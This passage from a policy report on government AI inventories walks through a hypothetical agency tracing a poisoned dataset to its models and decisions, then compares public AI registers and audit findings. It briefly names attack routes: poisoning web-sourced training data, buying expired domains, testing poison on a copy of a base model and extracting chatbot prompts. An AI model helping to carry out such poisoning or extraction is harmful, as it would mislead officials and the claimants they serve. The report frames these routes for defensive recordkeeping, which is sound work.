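2. **Find the models.** Staff start with the website and add every entry made from it. They then add every entry made from those, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The first round adds D3, the second adds D5 and M2, and the third adds M4. The search never reaches the fraud-risk model, so the agency can keep using it.

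3. **Restore the last good versions.** M1 is the latest version of the assistant trained without D3, so the agency brings it back. It should not also restore the retrieval store from August, because the guidance has changed since then. M1 has never run with the current prompt and guidance, so staff test the combination first. The letter sorter has no earlier version, and people have to sort the letters until the agency can train a clean one.

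4. **Find the decisions.** The logs show that caseworkers decided 60,000 claims between 1 September and 12 October and consulted the assistant on 9,000 of them. The letter sorter sent 24,000 letters to the routine queue, and 5,000 of these are still unanswered.

5. **Decide which cases to reopen.** Staff read the 5,000 unanswered letters first, since an urgent one may be among them. For the claims, they put the 9,000 logged questions to M1, using the prompt and passages from the time. In 400 cases M1 states a different rule from the one M2 gave. Some of these differences arise only because M1 is a weaker model, so officials check each answer against the guidance.

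The agency should first reopen the 120 of the 400 cases in which it refused or reduced a payment. It should contact the claimants itself, because people who received a plausible refusal have no reason to suspect the assistant and may have missed the deadline for an appeal. In the other 280 cases, the claimant may have received too much, or the caseworker may have ignored the assistant's answer.

M1 and M2 might also make the same error, for instance because both use the same base model. Officials therefore review a random 300 of the remaining 8,600 cases by hand. If they find no wrong decisions, the decisions are probably wrong in fewer than 1% of those cases (86). Officials could reasonably stop there, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify checking all 8,600.

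Sotiropoulos notes that developers cannot always restore a good version and may have to train a new model. For a fraud-detection system, the guide recommends keeping manual procedures that staff can use in the meantime. An agency that uses a model to sort letters can do the same only if it still employs people who know how to sort them.

### The same trace with one link missing

Suppose the person who created D5 entered its source as "internal sample" and did not mention D3. The search starts from the website and finds D3 and then M2, but misses D5. The agency restores M1, reopens the 120 claims and reports that it has dealt with the problem. The letter sorter keeps running, and nobody rereads the 5,000 letters.

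The search returns an answer that looks complete even when the inventory is not, and it produces no error message. If each link has a 95% chance of being recorded, a path with four links, such as the one from the website to a claimant's letter, is complete only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

If the agency had computed a hash for every document, staff could find the missing link between D5 and D3, because the 250 poisoned documents in D5 would have the same hashes as their originals in D3. A hash of each whole collection would not help, because the two collections are different files. If someone had trimmed the documents before saving them, staff would have to search for similar wording instead. A routine audit might have caught the problem earlier, because "internal sample" does not identify the source dataset.

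If the logs did not show which caseworkers had consulted the assistant, the agency could still find both models but could not separate the 9,000 affected claims from the other 51,000. It would have to check all 60,000, which at 20 minutes a claim would take 20,000 hours instead of 3,000. The agency might not be able to afford this, even though it would know that it had harmed some of the claimants.

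### What government registers contain

Existing public registers would help little with such a trace. The US reporting form has one free-text field for data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate a model. It asks for a link to the federal data catalogue only if the data has to be public. OMB's list of fields has no entry for the model's version, a dataset's hash or the text of a prompt. The 2025 form also dropped a question about whether documentation of the model's training was available, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*.

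A system like the staff assistant might not get its own entry unless its use is high-impact, because OMB's list of uses for consolidated reporting includes "searching for agency information using a knowledge retrieval system".

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals directly with the public. The template has fields for the model's version and the data used to develop it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January.

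Canada opened a federal AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. The Dutch algorithm register, which dates from 2022, also covers algorithms that do not learn from data and has fields for the legal basis of each entry.

| Register | Datasets | Model version | Prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One free-text description | No field | No field |
| United Kingdom | Description and source of development data | Yes | No field |
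| Canada | General description of data sources | No field | No field |
| Netherlands | General description, sometimes with links | No field | No field |

None of the four is designed to show which systems share a dataset, which is reasonable for a register whose readers mainly want to know where government uses AI. But the register that US agencies must publish by law omits prompts and hashes, while ETSI's standard and the UK code, which cover them, are generally voluntary. An agency under pressure will probably complete the legally required register and postpone the records it would need after an attack.

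### Errors in the US inventory

Even the simpler public records have often been wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

The 2026 audit of the IRS suggests that the problem has persisted. The agency's internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, and GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development. One entry covered three different uses of the same audit-selection tool. IRS policy requires staff to document a model's data, inputs and outputs before the model goes into operation, so some details missing from the inventory may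 be recorded elsewhere.

Missing entries are more serious than blank fields, because nobody can correct an entry that doesn't exist. The IRS had left out of its inventory the AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they had not known the service involved AI. The inventory also omitted several contracted tools for building criminal cases. A system for spotting possible insider threats, which the IRS began to develop in November 2022, did not appear until June 2025.

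Smaller agencies have also struggled to publish inventories. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024 and released its first, listing seven AI uses, in March 2026.

The dispute at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is now about whether complete entries are informative. GAO had told the department to verify the accuracy of its inventory submissions and now lists that recommendation as implemented. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have not met even the current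 administration's minimal standards.

In the inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint matching app used by ICE, the department answered the question about monitoring for harm with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. According to EconoTimes, the entry also states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. An auditor who checks for blank fields would pass this entry, but someone wrongly identified by the app would learn almost nothing from it.

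### The burden on small bodies

The most practical objection to a detailed inventory is that small bodies cannot maintain one. Even the IRS, a large agency, suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Its officials told GAO they would rather receive an entry with only a name, a contact and a business unit than no entry.

A partial entry at least shows that a system exists, but an entry without links is useless for tracing. An agency could accept partial entries for systems still in development, but not let a system go live until its entry lists its datasets, model and prompts.

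A small body also has less to record. A council with one bought chatbot may need only three entries, for the supplier's model, the system prompt and the collection of planning guidance. Sotiropoulos treats the requirement to publish model hashes as not applicable to such a chatbot, because the council uses the supplier's model remotely and has no model of its own to distribute. Under the guide, the frequency of "regular" tasks can also depend on risk, from continuous or daily for high-risk systems to quarterly or annual for low-risk ones.

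Software can fill in much of the inventory. A training program can record the new model's version, the hashes of the files it read, the date and the test results. Tools can also produce a machine-readable list of a model's components, which Sotiropoulos describes as an optional safeguard for a fraud-detection system. People still have to enter the custodian, the permitted purposes and the approver, because these depend on decisions that the software has no access to.

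An inventory can also save work. Two IRS units built separate AI tools to analyse the same tax form. Officials told GAO they might have avoided the time and expense of developing one if they had known about the other.

### How inventories go out of date

An inventory can become outdated. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses and required them to update their inventories accordingly. FedScoop reported in July that DHS had only just posted its update.

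Annual reporting almost guarantees such gaps, because staff have to remember a year of changes at once. If the software that puts a new model or prompt into service also updates the inventory, the inventory cannot easily fall out of date. The agency should keep each earlier version with a note of what changed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* still offers the lists from 2023 and 2024, but it provides the 2025 list as two files dated about four weeks apart, with no explanation of whether their contents differ.

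Automatic updates miss systems that never went through the agency's software, such as the AI inside a contractor's service. IRS procurement officials pointed out that searching contracts for "AI" may also miss some, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. Requiring suppliers to disclose any AI they use, and to report later changes, would be more reliable.

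An agency can estimate how much is missing by comparing the inventory with a separate search. Suppose the inventory lists 90 systems, a search of contracts and network records finds 40, and 30 appear in both. The inventory contains 30 of the 40, or 75%, which suggests a total of about

90 × 40 / 30 = 120 systems

About 30 systems would then be missing from the inventory, and the search has found 10 of them. The calculation assumes that the search finds unlisted systems as easily as listed ones. The inventory and the search are both likely to miss AI hidden inside a contractor's service, so the true total is probably higher.

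### What to publish

Publishing everything in the inventory would help attackers. With the exact web addresses and collection dates, they could buy an expired domain or time an edit to a page. If they knew the base model, they could test poisoned data on a copy before using it. If a published prompt contained the threshold for an investigation, claimants could see which answers to avoid.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A researcher who discovers that attackers have poisoned a dataset can warn an agency that uses it only if that use is public. Claimants and their lawyers also need to know that a system exists before they can challenge it. Officials may be tempted to withhold entries for worse reasons than security. EconoTimes reports that an inspector general found 66 AI uses that DHS had left out of public reporting without a formal justification.

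OMB's rule, a sensible starting point, is that an agency may withhold only the details of a use that it cannot release and must publish the rest. Avoiding embarrassment or hiding inefficiency is not a valid reason to withhold details. For sensitive law enforcement tools, GAO suggests a brief entry in the main internal inventory and a separate, more detailed one that fewer people can see.

The benefits agency could divide its fields as follows.

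| Asset | Public | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name, general source, custodian, permitted purposes, review date | Addresses and dates for each document, future collection times |
| Models | Purpose, supplier, summary of test results | Exact version, known weaknesses, score thresholds |
| Prompts | Purpose, systems using it, date of last change, approving office | Full text, author's name |

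An agency could publish some prompts in full. Governments often publish the guidance they give their staff, and a system prompt serves a similar purpose. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, so the agency should leave out anything that would cause serious harm if leaked.

When the text of a prompt has to stay internal, the agency can add a long random value to each version, so that nobody can work out the text by testing guesses against the hash, and publish the hash of the combined text on the day the version takes effect. If a claimant later appeals, the agency can give the tribunal the prompt and the random value in confidence. The tribunal can then recompute the hash and confirm that the agency had committed to this exact text before the dispute began. It would still need the agency's logs to establish that the assistant was using that version when it answered the caseworker.
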